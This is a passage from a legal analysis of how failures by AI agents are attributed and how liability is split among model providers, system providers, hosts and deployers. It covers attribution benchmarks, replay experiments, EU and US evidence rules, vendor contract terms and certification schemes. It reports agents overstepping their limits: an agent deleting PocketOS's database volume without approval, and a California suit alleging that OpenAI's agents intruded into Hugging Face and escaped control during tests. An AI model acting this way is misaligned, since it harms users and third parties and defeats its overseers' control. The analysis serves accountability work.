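Recent models also do fairly well without such help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best on Who&When's short logs, correctly identifying 52.4% of the faulty steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, with 39.3%.

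All these scores depend on what the log contains. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete logs and had an AI agent search each log for the cause. It found the right step in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when they removed the inputs and the description of the system. OpenTelemetry's default settings also leave out inputs, so a company that uses them may make its own accidents much harder to explain.

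An attribution tool's high accuracy score can also be misleading. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the step marked as decisive was usually the last one, so a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the same rule did little better than chance. A lawyer who faces an attribution tool in court should ask how much more accurate it is than that rule.

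### Replaying a failure with one component changed

Reading a log gives an investigator only a hypothesis about the cause, which replay can test. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before the suspected step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that allows five kinds of change: having the same model decide again, forcing a different action, altering a tool's result, editing what the model had read, or swapping the model for another. Altering a tool's result tests the tool provider's part, editing the instructions tests what the system provider or deployer wrote, and swapping the model tests the model provider's part.

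One replay proves little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may do something different each time. Take the travel agency's agent, which cancelled booking 4182 when the customer had asked it to cancel 4128. Suppose an investigator restarts it 40 times from each of four points in the log, on a test copy of the airline's system:

| Restart point | Reruns that cancel the right booking | Share of the lost chance |
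|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 36 of 40 (90%) | |
| After the agent searches by surname and gets two bookings | 18 of 40 (45%) | 50% |
| After it writes that 4182 is the customer's booking | 2 of 40 (5%) | 44% |
| After it sends the cancellation | 0 of 40 | 6% |

The middle column estimates the agent's chance of success from each point. The last column divides each drop by the starting chance, so the search accounts for (90 − 45) ÷ 90, or half the loss. From the second point, the agent gets the booking right 45% of the time with nothing changed, so an investigator who swapped the model there and saw one rerun succeed would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was at fault.

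Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using about 331 reruns for each. They then checked where four AI judges had placed the first mistake. Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels fell where the chance of success dropped most, and at about two thirds of the labels it did not drop at all. A human expert did not do much better, with no drop at five of the ten labels tested. The biggest drop usually came while the agent was only reading files, before it had changed anything.

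In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success declined over many steps, so no single step was decisive. A simulation suggested that, even with all those reruns, the method would identify the exact step only 28% of the time. It was better at finding the point after which the agent had almost no chance of recovering. That point may be more useful to a court, because a safeguard that would have operated only after it would probably not have helped.

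Restarting alone cannot reveal a fault present in every run. If the airline's search tool always lists similar bookings confusingly, the starting 90% chance of success already includes the effect of that confusion, and the tool never causes a drop, so the investigator has to change the tool. Suppose that, from the point where the agent has the two bookings, another model succeeds in 38 of 40 reruns (95%), the original model with a clearer list succeeds in 36 (90%), and the other model with the clearer list succeeds every time.

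Swapping the model gains 50 percentage points. With 40 reruns on each side, the true gain is probably between about 33 and 67 points, which is good evidence that the model mattered. But the clearer list gains 45 points, so the two gains add up to 95 when only 55 were possible. Shah handles such overlaps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every possible order of making the changes. Swapping the model gains 50 points if done first and 10 if done second, an average of 30. Clarifying the list gains 45 points if done first and 5 if done second, an average of 25. The two averages add up to 55.

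Shah tested this on artificial examples with known answers and excluded real tools whose actions have lasting effects. This seriously limits its use in liability cases, because most accidents worth suing over involve such tools. The deletion could not be repeated 40 times on PocketOS's live database, so Railway would have to supply a faithful copy of its system.

Reruns also need a comparison group. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reruns the agent five times with a corrected action and five times with its original action as a placebo, and counts only the difference. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average, though its lead over the others was too small to be reliable. The paper excludes failures from which the agent often recovered by itself, but a real accident may be rare. If the PocketOS agent would have deleted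 the volume only once in 1,000 attempts, nearly every replay with the original model would end well, and an investigator would need thousands of reruns to compare that model with another.

The replay must also match what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random and replayed each one several times. Replays of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state omitted the position of the random number generator. The final result never changed in this test, which used no language model. Still, two experts who compared only their own replays could agree and both be wrong about what the agent had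 done, so they should first check the replays against the original log.

To replay an incident, an investigator needs the log, the exact version of the model, the built-in instructions and the state of each tool, and several companies may hold these. If the model provider has retired that version, nobody outside the company can run the replay.

### Why the decisive step does not settle fault

The way each benchmark defines the cause of a failure affects who is blamed for it. Who&When marks the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues mark the point where a component responsible for checking the work missed the mistake. In the PocketOS case, the earliest decisive mistake was probably the model's choice to delete a volume. But if Cursor's software was supposed to ask for confirmation and did not, the second definition would place the failure with Cursor. Two honest experts using sound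 methods could therefore read the same log and blame different companies.

The "agents" in Who&When are also roles within one system, often running on the same model. A court that knows the browsing agent failed still does not know whether the model, its instructions or the page it read was responsible. Showing that correcting a step prevents the failure does not rule out other causes. *TrajAudit* (2026), which tested corrections in coding tasks by resuming the agent, concludes only that the corrected step lay on a path leading to the failure.

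Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif looked for one in each of 596 failed customer service tasks and could verify one in only 66 (11%). In most cases, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. If an agent causes harm by giving up without telling anyone, the useful evidence is evidence of who should have noticed that it had stopped.

In negligence, the claimant has to show what reasonable care would have changed. Replacing 4182 with 4128 in a replay would always save the other traveller's ticket, but this shows only that a perfect choice would have avoided the harm. A better replay would add the precaution that the claimant says was missing, such as a request to confirm the passenger's name, and count how often the agent still cancels the wrong booking. For a design defect claim, the replay would use the safer design instead of the precaution.

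Sometimes no replay is needed. For example, an engineer can tell from the code of Railway's API that a 48-hour delay would have left time to reverse the deletion. Evidence about ordinary software is often this firm, whereas evidence about a model is expressed in percentages. This gives claimants another reason to blame the software around the model.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Under Article 9 of the EU's new product liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a very long log. A defendant can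 also obtain evidence from the claimant.

The family whose assistant erased ten years of photographs could make its claim plausible by showing that the photographs existed, that the assistant ran that evening and that the files were gone afterward. It could then ask for the log, the built-in instructions and the company's tests.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect or its causal link to the damage in certain situations:

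| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption | How the company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered | Prove by other evidence that the product was safe |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Show that the product was nevertheless as safe as people could expect |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Show that the product worked properly |
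| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Show that something else caused the damage |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

The last presumption was written with products like AI agents in mind. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and under them the claimant need not explain how a particular system makes proof difficult. A family with a complete log that nobody can interpret could still win if a defect is likely. National courts will have to decide what "likely" requires and how far it falls below ordinary proof.

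Under these rules, finding the failed component is less urgent for the victim, because the manufacturer of a defective assistant is also liable for the model inside it. The family needs to identify the component only if it wants to sue the component's maker. The manufacturer will want to identify it to recover its costs, but a company suing its supplier can't rely on the presumptions, which are for people claiming compensation.

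Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if the family sues only the system provider, the order will not necessarily cover logs that the model provider holds. A company also cannot disclose a log it never made. According to the recitals, a product that lacks logging required by law counts as breaking a safety rule, so the court would presume a defect. But the AI Act's logging duties will not cover an ordinary photograph assistant, even once they apply.

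### American discovery and lost logs

In American federal courts, a claimant can obtain extensive evidence from the other side, but only if the complaint first contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. Otherwise, the judge will dismiss it. A victim who knows only that an agent deleted some files may struggle to say what each company did wrong, because the facts are in logs the victim has not yet seen.

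Once the case proceeds, the parties can demand documents and data that are relevant and proportionate to its needs. They can also subpoena companies they have not sued, so a claimant who sues Cursor can ask Anthropic for its record of the model calls. A party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". As the applicants suing Workday found, this may exclude data that the company has no legal right to obtain from its customers. A contract that gives a company access to its partners' logs can therefore also help the victim.

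A company must preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Before then, it may generally delete logs on its usual schedule. Suppose a system provider deletes its logs after 30 days. If the traveller whose ticket vanished complains on day 40, the log is gone and the company has broken no duty to preserve it. If she complains on day 20 and threatens to sue, the company should stop the automatic deletion. In the PocketOS case, Crane publicly blamed both Cursor and Railway within days, so both companies probably had reason to keep everything.

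Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic evidence it should have preserved because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. The rule provides no remedy if the claimant can get the same information elsewhere, such as from the airline's copy. If the claimant cannot, and the loss harms the claimant's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the log disappeared. The court must find that the company intended to deprive the claimant of the evidence before it can presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company.

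Until 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through carelessness. The drafters of the current rule ended this partly because companies had begun keeping enormous amounts of data for fear of losing something. State courts follow their own rules, some of which are less demanding.

Rule 37(e) does not cover information that was never recorded. A company can face sanctions under the rule for carelessly deleting a log after a complaint, but not for having switched off logging a year earlier. For AI agents, this wrongly rewards companies for not keeping logs.

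### Getting a log into evidence

A party that has a log must also show that the log is genuine. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For machine-made records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party meet this standard with evidence that describes the system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify these records instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers the record itself, and Rule 902(14) covers a copy, which is usually matched to the original by comparing hashes. The other side can still argue that the contents are wrong.

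Most action logs should meet these low standards. But the rule on machine records combines two questions, whether a record is genuine and whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses abolishing the rule. An October 2025 memorandum for the federal committee on evidence rules warned that doing so could have unintended effects on simpler machine-made evidence.

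Hearsay rules restrict second-hand statements, but they provide little protection against a program's output because they concern statements by people. That is sensible for a timestamp but more worrying for the PocketOS agent's "confession" or an AI tool's conclusion that the model provider's component failed. Both express something like an expert's opinion, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

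Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses this problem. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judge would have to find that the evidence meets Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which include sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

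The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and discussed the comments on 7 May 2026. The committee then decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

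The Association's objection is fair where a human expert uses an attribution tool and defends the result in court, because Rule 702 then applies directly. It is weaker when a party offers the tool's report alone. If a judge did test DeFA's report under Rule 702, the tool's 52.7% accuracy would be of limited help, because it is an average over benchmark failures and does not give the probability that the tool is right about this log. The figure therefore does not meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" merely by being just over half. A party would need to show how the tool performs on accidents of the same kind, and preferably confirm its answer by replay.

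### Yao's remedy for poor logging

Yao would put much more pressure on companies to keep logs. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard, the developer or deployer that controls the recording would have to keep a tamper-evident log. If the log is missing, selective or self-serving, a court could treat this as evidence of a defective design. It could also assume that the missing record would have hurt the company (an adverse inference), or shift the burden of proof so that the company must show it was not responsible.

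This goes well beyond Rule 37(e), because it would apply to logs that never existed and would not require bad intent. That breadth is its main attraction, because someone has to lose when the record is missing, and it is better for that to be a company that could have switched on logging than a traveller who had never heard of it. The threat of losing would also encourage companies to keep better logs.

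The part about defective design is less convincing. Poor logging causes harm only when a good log would have let somebody notice the problem and stop it in time. A missing log did not cause the loss of PocketOS's database, because the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

A bigger difficulty is that the company that failed to log may not be the one whose component failed. Imagine 100 accidents in which the system provider kept no usable log. Its own software caused 30, the model caused 50 and a tool caused 20. If the burden of proof shifts to the system provider, it will often be unable to clear itself without the log. In the worst case it loses all 100 cases, including the 70 that somebody else caused. It could seek contribution from the model provider, but it would need the record it failed to keep. The model provider would escape the cost of its 50 accidents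 and have less reason to improve the model.

The rule works better in the earlier refund example, where a payment agent shortened an instruction before passing it on. The logs on either side of that agent already show that its company was at fault, so the inference only confirms them. The rule does most harm when several explanations are still possible.

A narrower version would keep most of the benefit. A court could infer the fact the missing entry would have recorded, without deciding the whole case. If Cursor had kept no record of approvals, the court could assume it never asked PocketOS for confirmation. That assumption would help show a breach by Cursor but leave open whether Anthropic's model or Railway's API also contributed. The burden could also shift only in the victim's claim, so the companies would still have to prove their cases against one another in the ordinary way.

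Yao's rule would also apply to people it was probably not meant for. Andrew, whose assistant allegedly removed a stranger from a gym waitlist, was running OpenClaw himself, so he controlled its logs. A business that is the victim may have turned off logging to save money, or deleted old messages because privacy law required it. Courts would need to ask whether that particular party should have kept the missing record.

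### California's suit against OpenAI

Disputes over missing records have already reached the courts. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The suit concerns the intrusion into Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during testing in July, along with other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests, and that the company ignored warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

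In the complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

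Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI's reply mostly describes what it disclosed about the Hugging Face intrusion and its aftermath, while the state's complaint is about the other incidents. Those incidents matter because earlier escapes would help prove that the Hugging Face intrusion was foreseeable, much as the support thread about another deleted volume helps PocketOS.

Bonta's office could also issue subpoenas before it sued, which private victims ordinarily cannot do. If the state obtained as little information as it alleges, a private claimant with no log would find it even harder to write a plausible complaint.

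The case is unlikely to clarify much about how to divide liability among companies in a chain. OpenAI made the models and ran the agents, so it was the model provider, system provider and deployer. If the court finds that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, it will not have to decide whether the model or the software around it was at fault, because OpenAI would be responsible for both.

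## Contracts between providers: caps, indemnities and duties to keep records

Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, the PocketOS deletion involved several separate companies, which had divided much of the risk by contract before the agent acted. PocketOS used Railway and Cursor under their makers' terms, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, bought access to Claude from Anthropic. The standard terms in each contract leave most losses with the buyer.

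### What the standard terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its models. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover people who use Cursor, unless their employer has signed a separate agreement. OpenAI had no part in the PocketOS deletion, but it sells models in much the same way as Anthropic, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on agents.

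These documents change often. The table uses Anthropic's terms as of 23 November 2026 and Anysphere's as of 1 September 2026. For OpenAI, it combines the November service terms with the May 2025 version of the main agreement for business customers. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer version of that agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 with the same twelve-month cap. It also dates the Anthropic terms in force in May 2026 to 17 June 2025, well before the PocketOS deletion.

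| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, for agents' actions and for supervising them | The user, for all activity under the account and all risks of using the output |
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | The service will match its documentation | None ("as is") |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Payments in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more |
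| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Claims the customer covers | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or prohibited uses | Claims about misuse, breach of the terms or law, or its inputs |
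| Customer's right to logs | None | Some access for ChatGPT Enterprise administrators | None |

A customer as large as Anysphere has probably negotiated private terms with Anthropic, so the standard ones may show only where the bargaining began.

Railway, the host platform, has similar terms. A customer accepts its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* by using the service. Railway's summary of its enterprise terms lists caps on direct and indirect damages, without an amount, and reciprocal indemnities for intellectual property claims and "third-party damages". The terms also cover exporting the customer's own data when the contract ends, but may not cover Railway's logs. For ordinary customers, Railway lists limits on its warranties and caps on its liability.

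If PocketOS was an enterprise customer and a rental firm sued it over the lost bookings, PocketOS might be able to pass the claim to Railway under the indemnity for third-party damages. But the indemnity is mutual, so if the firm sued Railway instead, Railway might pass the claim to PocketOS. The outcome would depend on which acts trigger each party's duty to indemnify.

### The terms applied to PocketOS

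If PocketOS paid $200 a month for Cursor, Anysphere's standard terms would limit its claim to $1,200, even if it proved negligence.

Under one clause, a user who turns on any Cursor feature that runs the agent's code without asking first accepts all the resulting risks, including data loss. Crane left open whether Cursor was set to ask for confirmation. If the automatic feature was off, PocketOS could argue that it never used the agent's suggestion, because nobody accepted it. That argument would help show that Anysphere was liable, but it would not raise the cap.

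OpenAI gave business customers a warranty that its services would conform to their documentation "in all material respects". A similar warranty from Anysphere would have let PocketOS enforce the passage about guardrails in Cursor's documentation, but Anysphere disclaims all warranties. PocketOS would instead have to argue that the documentation misled it, which is harder.

PocketOS apparently had no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic's liability cap would not bind PocketOS. Courts are reluctant to award tort damages for purely financial loss, and that protects Anthropic more than its own terms do.

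### How a stranger's claim travels down the chain

Caps limit what a customer can recover, whereas indemnities can make the customer pay for a third party's claim. Suppose a rental firm sues Anthropic for negligence over the PocketOS deletion and wins $200,000. The firm never agreed to a cap, so Anthropic owes the full amount and seeks reimbursement.

Anthropic would first seek indemnity from Anysphere, which agreed to cover third-party claims "related to" its own or its users' inputs. Everything a model does follows from some input, so Anthropic could read this as covering nearly any accident. Anysphere would answer that the clause concerns material it had no right to submit, such as stolen data. OpenAI's agreement is clearer because it requires customers to cover any third-party claim related to their applications. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's liability cap limits these indemnities.

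Anysphere would then try to recover the loss from PocketOS, whose indemnity covers misuse of Cursor and breach of its terms. Asking a coding agent to do routine work in staging is hardly misuse. Texas law governs Anysphere's terms, and Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract specifically provides for it. Anysphere's clause does not, which also helps PocketOS. Anysphere, in the middle of the chain, would probably bear the loss.

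The wording for consumers is broader. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, make users responsible for all "Actions" that the service takes for them and require them to indemnify Anthropic against losses arising from their use of those actions. If Alice's assistant came with this clause, its provider could ask her to pay for the break-in at Z, although she had told the agent to consult her first. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause, on grounds that depend on her country's consumer law.

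The companies would also have to argue about the same log in different places. Anthropic's business customers outside Europe must take disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, while Anysphere's users must sue in one of two Texas counties. A Texas court could hold Anysphere liable because the model ignored its instructions. That finding would not ordinarily bind the arbitrator, who could then decide that Cursor should have required a confirmation, and Anysphere would lose both cases.

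### Model providers and host platforms

Nothing in the PocketOS story suggests a contract between Anthropic and Railway that covers the deletion. If there is none, neither company has capped what it owes the other or promised to keep or share records. If Claude had damaged Railway's own servers, as Alice's agent damaged Z's, Railway could then have claimed the whole loss from Anthropic, provided it could prove a tort.

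Anthropic's contract with its customer makes that proof harder to obtain. Prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic may not simply give them to an injured host, though it may disclose them when a law or court order requires it. This restriction is one cause of the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe. If the customer asks, Anthropic must also promptly destroy the prompts and outputs, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. A customer that suspects its own software caused an accident could therefore ask Anthropic to destroy evidence before anyone has threatened to sue. Anthropic itself can get information from customers, who must answer its reasonable questions about how they use the service.

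Some model providers contract directly with the services on which agents act. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), updated on 17 December 2025, apply to companies that connect an app to ChatGPT. The developer must keep its API secure, report breaches promptly, and indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims "arising from or relating to" its app, API or website. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100. OpenAI also requires an indemnity from merchants that supply product listings, and caps its liability to them at $1,000.

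Suppose the airline in the travel example publishes such an app, and ChatGPT sends it the wrong booking number. The airline cancels the ticket as requested, and the traveller sues OpenAI. The indemnity, read literally, makes the airline pay because the claim relates to its API, even though the model made the mistake. Courts often require clearer wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, but the airline would still start from a worse position than Railway, which had signed nothing.

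### Terms that customers could ask for

In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry quotes several people who expect the present pattern to break down. Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge argues that the disclaimers are based on an operator's control over the software's output, and that agents remove this control. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, traces the terms to ordinary business software, where buyers have accepted such caps for decades. Khater's point is strongest when a product offers no usable approval step. If a customer turned one off to save time, it is still somewhat reasonable to assume that the operator had control.

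Most of the possible improvements already exist in other kinds of technology contract.

**A schedule of permitted actions** would write the agent's scope into the contract. The travel agency's schedule might let the agent cancel a booking that belongs to the customer who wrote in and refund up to $300 without asking, but bar it from acting on group bookings. This is much more useful evidence than a phrase like "booking management". But the schedule can conflict with other permission records, so the contract should specify which takes precedence. Contracts already rank their own documents this way. The US government version of OpenAI's agreement, for instance, puts the order form above the general terms. Few lawyers would think to include an access token in the ranking, so the schedule should state that the agent's permissions do not expand when its token technically allows more.

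A higher liability cap could apply when the agent acts outside the schedule. Lawyers call this a super-cap and often use one for data breaches. The higher cap gives the supplier a reason to enforce the schedule's limits in software instead of only describing them to the model. Suppliers would respond by raising prices or by insisting on a vaguer schedule, which would make the higher cap nearly useless.

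**Indemnities based on control** would make each company cover the failures it could have prevented. The system provider would cover a missing approval step, the tool provider a tool that didn't do what it was commanded to do, and the deployer the access tokens it issued. The model provider's share is the hardest to define, because no model follows instructions every time. The provider could promise a measured rate of compliance on agreed tests, but one accident would not show that it had broken the promise. The scheme also needs a default split for accidents with several causes, since the PocketOS deletion would have triggered nearly every indemnity at once.

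Khater suggests a partial indemnity for losses from seriously inaccurate outputs in high-stakes work, and a warranty of accuracy for the particular use. Khater also suggests a continuing duty to disclose known problems, which may be more useful than the indemnity or the warranty. Negligence claims need evidence from before the accident, and this duty would produce it. It might also have required Railway to alert all its customers after the similar deletion in mid-April.

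**Duties to keep records** need more detail than "the supplier shall maintain logs". The contract should list the fields to record, set a retention period, require both sides to stop routine deletion once either reports an accident, and give each side a copy of the records in a readable format. These duties should also outlast the contract. OpenAI's agreement provides for deleting customer content within 30 days of termination unless the law requires otherwise, and Anysphere may delete it when a user leaves. A customer that cancels after an accident could therefore trigger the deletion of its own evidence.

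**A right to reverse transactions** would let a deployer undo what its agent agreed to. IMDA's working group imagined a company whose agents buy goods continuously while staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Sellers would reasonably dislike this because the buyer could cancel an order if the price fell after its agent placed it. Limiting the right to purchases that the log shows were outside the schedule would prevent most of that abuse. The right cannot retrieve leaked documents, and for deleted data a better remedy is to have the host delay carrying out deletions.

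### Who can get better terms

Customers differ greatly in their bargaining power. Barry reports Khater's view that large financial institutions could demand all three of Khater's terms, though most do not. A company the size of PocketOS usually accepts the provider's standard form or goes to another provider, whose standard form looks much the same.

The US government's version of OpenAI's agreement, approved on 30 April 2026, is a rare public example of the terms a powerful customer gets. The government does not indemnify OpenAI. The liability cap does not apply to fraud, to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence, or to any other liability that the law forbids limiting. Disputes follow federal contract procedure instead of going to private arbitration. The example overstates what bargaining can achieve, because federal law already generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities.

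Several important terms did not change. The government is still "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", the twelve-month cap still applies to ordinary negligence, and OpenAI's indemnity still covers only intellectual property claims. If a customer of that size did not obtain an indemnity for what an agent does, smaller customers are unlikely to get one.

IMDA's group worried that each company would disclaim or pass on whatever responsibility it could, until the burden fell on the end user. Its members asked whether such disclaimers should be restricted, and left the question for further study. Meanwhile, they wanted developers to describe an agent's limits in language users can understand, and not to advertise reliability while disclaiming it in the small print.

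### Certified delegation

Contracts cannot easily allocate responsibility between an agent's provider and a host platform that never chose to deal with that provider. Zhang and Xu propose public rules instead. Their scheme gives a certified agent a right of entry, and in return the agent's provider accepts duties towards the host and others.

The provider would have to log the state of the user's authorisation, each access and its time, the user's confirmations, any unusual outcomes and the system's responses. Certification would be specific to a task, so an agent certified to compare products could not pay for them. The user would have to separately confirm irreversible payments, changes to security settings and the deletion of important data. The host could still suspend a certified agent for a reason such as an expired token or abnormal traffic, but it would have to record the reason,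 keep emergency suspensions short, and let the provider fix the problem or appeal.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not yield a particular liability rule. The rule they propose rests instead on the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The last column applies this rule to PocketOS, which they do not discuss.

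| Party | Primary responsibility | In the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agent's scope, unsafe automation, missing logs, false claims of compliance | Anysphere, for a deletion nobody had requested |
| Host platform | Careless authentication or interface security; excluding certified agents arbitrarily | Railway, if account-wide tokens and instant deletion were careless |
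| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings | Apparently nothing, since PocketOS was at most careless with its token |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review; ignoring known risks | Whoever certified Cursor, if it had ignored earlier accidents |

The scheme divides responsibility between agent provider and host more clearly than the standard terms do and, unlike those terms, leaves little with the customer. It probably leaves too little, because the account holder's list omits carelessness with credentials. The scheme also treats "the agent provider" as one company, so it would not help Anysphere and Anthropic divide their part of the loss. Someone like Andrew, who ran OpenClaw himself, might be both provider and account holder.

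Much depends on who certifies. Hosts know their own systems best, but Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, would have a conflict of interest in certifying Perplexity's. A government agency would have no such conflict but might be too slow. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public supervision where the host competes with agent providers. They acknowledge that certifiers can be captured and that strict standards can keep small companies out.

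### A clause that makes liability depend on the log

A contract between a system provider and a deployer could use the log directly. For a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, the clause might run as follows:

1. The agent may read and change files in the staging environment. It may delete stored data only if a named employee approves that deletion.
2. The system provider logs every tool call with its arguments, the token used and any approval. Every minute it sends a hash of the latest entry to an outside timestamping service. Either party can have a copy of the log within five working days.
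3. If the log shows an action outside paragraph 1, the system provider bears the loss, up to a higher cap.
4. If the log shows an action within paragraph 1, the deployer bears the loss.
5. If the relevant entry is missing or does not match its timestamped hash, paragraph 3 applies, unless the deployer caused the gap.

This would have worked well for PocketOS. The log would show a deletion command and no approval, so Anysphere would pay without anyone having to find out why the model deleted the volume. Arguing about whether the deletion was in scope would also cost less than arguing about what caused it.

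It works badly when the agent does a permitted thing to the wrong target. If the travel agency's schedule allows cancellations and the agent cancels booking 4182 instead of 4128, paragraph 4 leaves the loss with the agency, even if the model misread the number. Limiting the schedule to bookings of the customer who wrote in would fix this case, but no drafter will think of every such limit, and accidents will be concentrated where limits are missing.

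The system provider can also exploit the clause without falsifying anything. It could set the software to request approval for every trivial step, so that tired employees approve a dangerous one and the loss moves to the deployer. It could draft paragraph 1 to allow "any action reasonably necessary for the task", which would make nearly every disaster the result of a permitted action. The log may be misleading too. If the agent writes and runs a script called "cleanup", the logged tool call shows only that a script ran, not that it deleted anything. The host's own record would show the deletion, but the host is not a party to the clause and has no duty to give anyone a copy.

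Paragraph 5 makes the system provider owe as much for a missing log as for a damaging one, because otherwise it would have a reason to lose the log. But the deployer then gains from a missing log whenever the true entry would show that the agent's action was permitted. Coding agents often run on the deployer's own computers, where the deployer can delete files. The exception for gaps the deployer caused is meant to prevent this, though proving who deleted the log may require the log. Sending encrypted entries to an independent custodian would be safer than sending only hashes, but would cost more.

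Even an effective clause would bind only Anysphere and PocketOS. Anysphere would owe PocketOS up to the higher cap but could recover no more than twelve months' fees from Anthropic. Lawyers usually address this by putting matching terms in the upstream contract, here the one between Anysphere and Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to agree.

### Legal limits on these terms

Under the doctrine of privity, a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it, so no term agreed between Anysphere and PocketOS can cap a rental firm's claim. Giving outsiders benefits is easier, because many legal systems let a contract name an outsider who may rely on it. Suppliers use this to their own advantage. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, extend the disclaimers and caps to its "Providers", a group that includes its licensors and service providers. The same technique could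 give an injured host or bystander a right to see the log, but none of the standard terms in the table does this.

Unfair-terms laws limit how far a company can exclude liability, even to its own customers. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which IMDA's group pointed to, follows a 1977 British statute. Under the Act, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only as far as is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' relative bargaining power, among other things, so a $100 cap on liability for an agent that can delete a company's database could be challenged. But a Singapore business that accepts Anthropic's standard terms also accepts California law, and may find it hard to rely on the Act at all.

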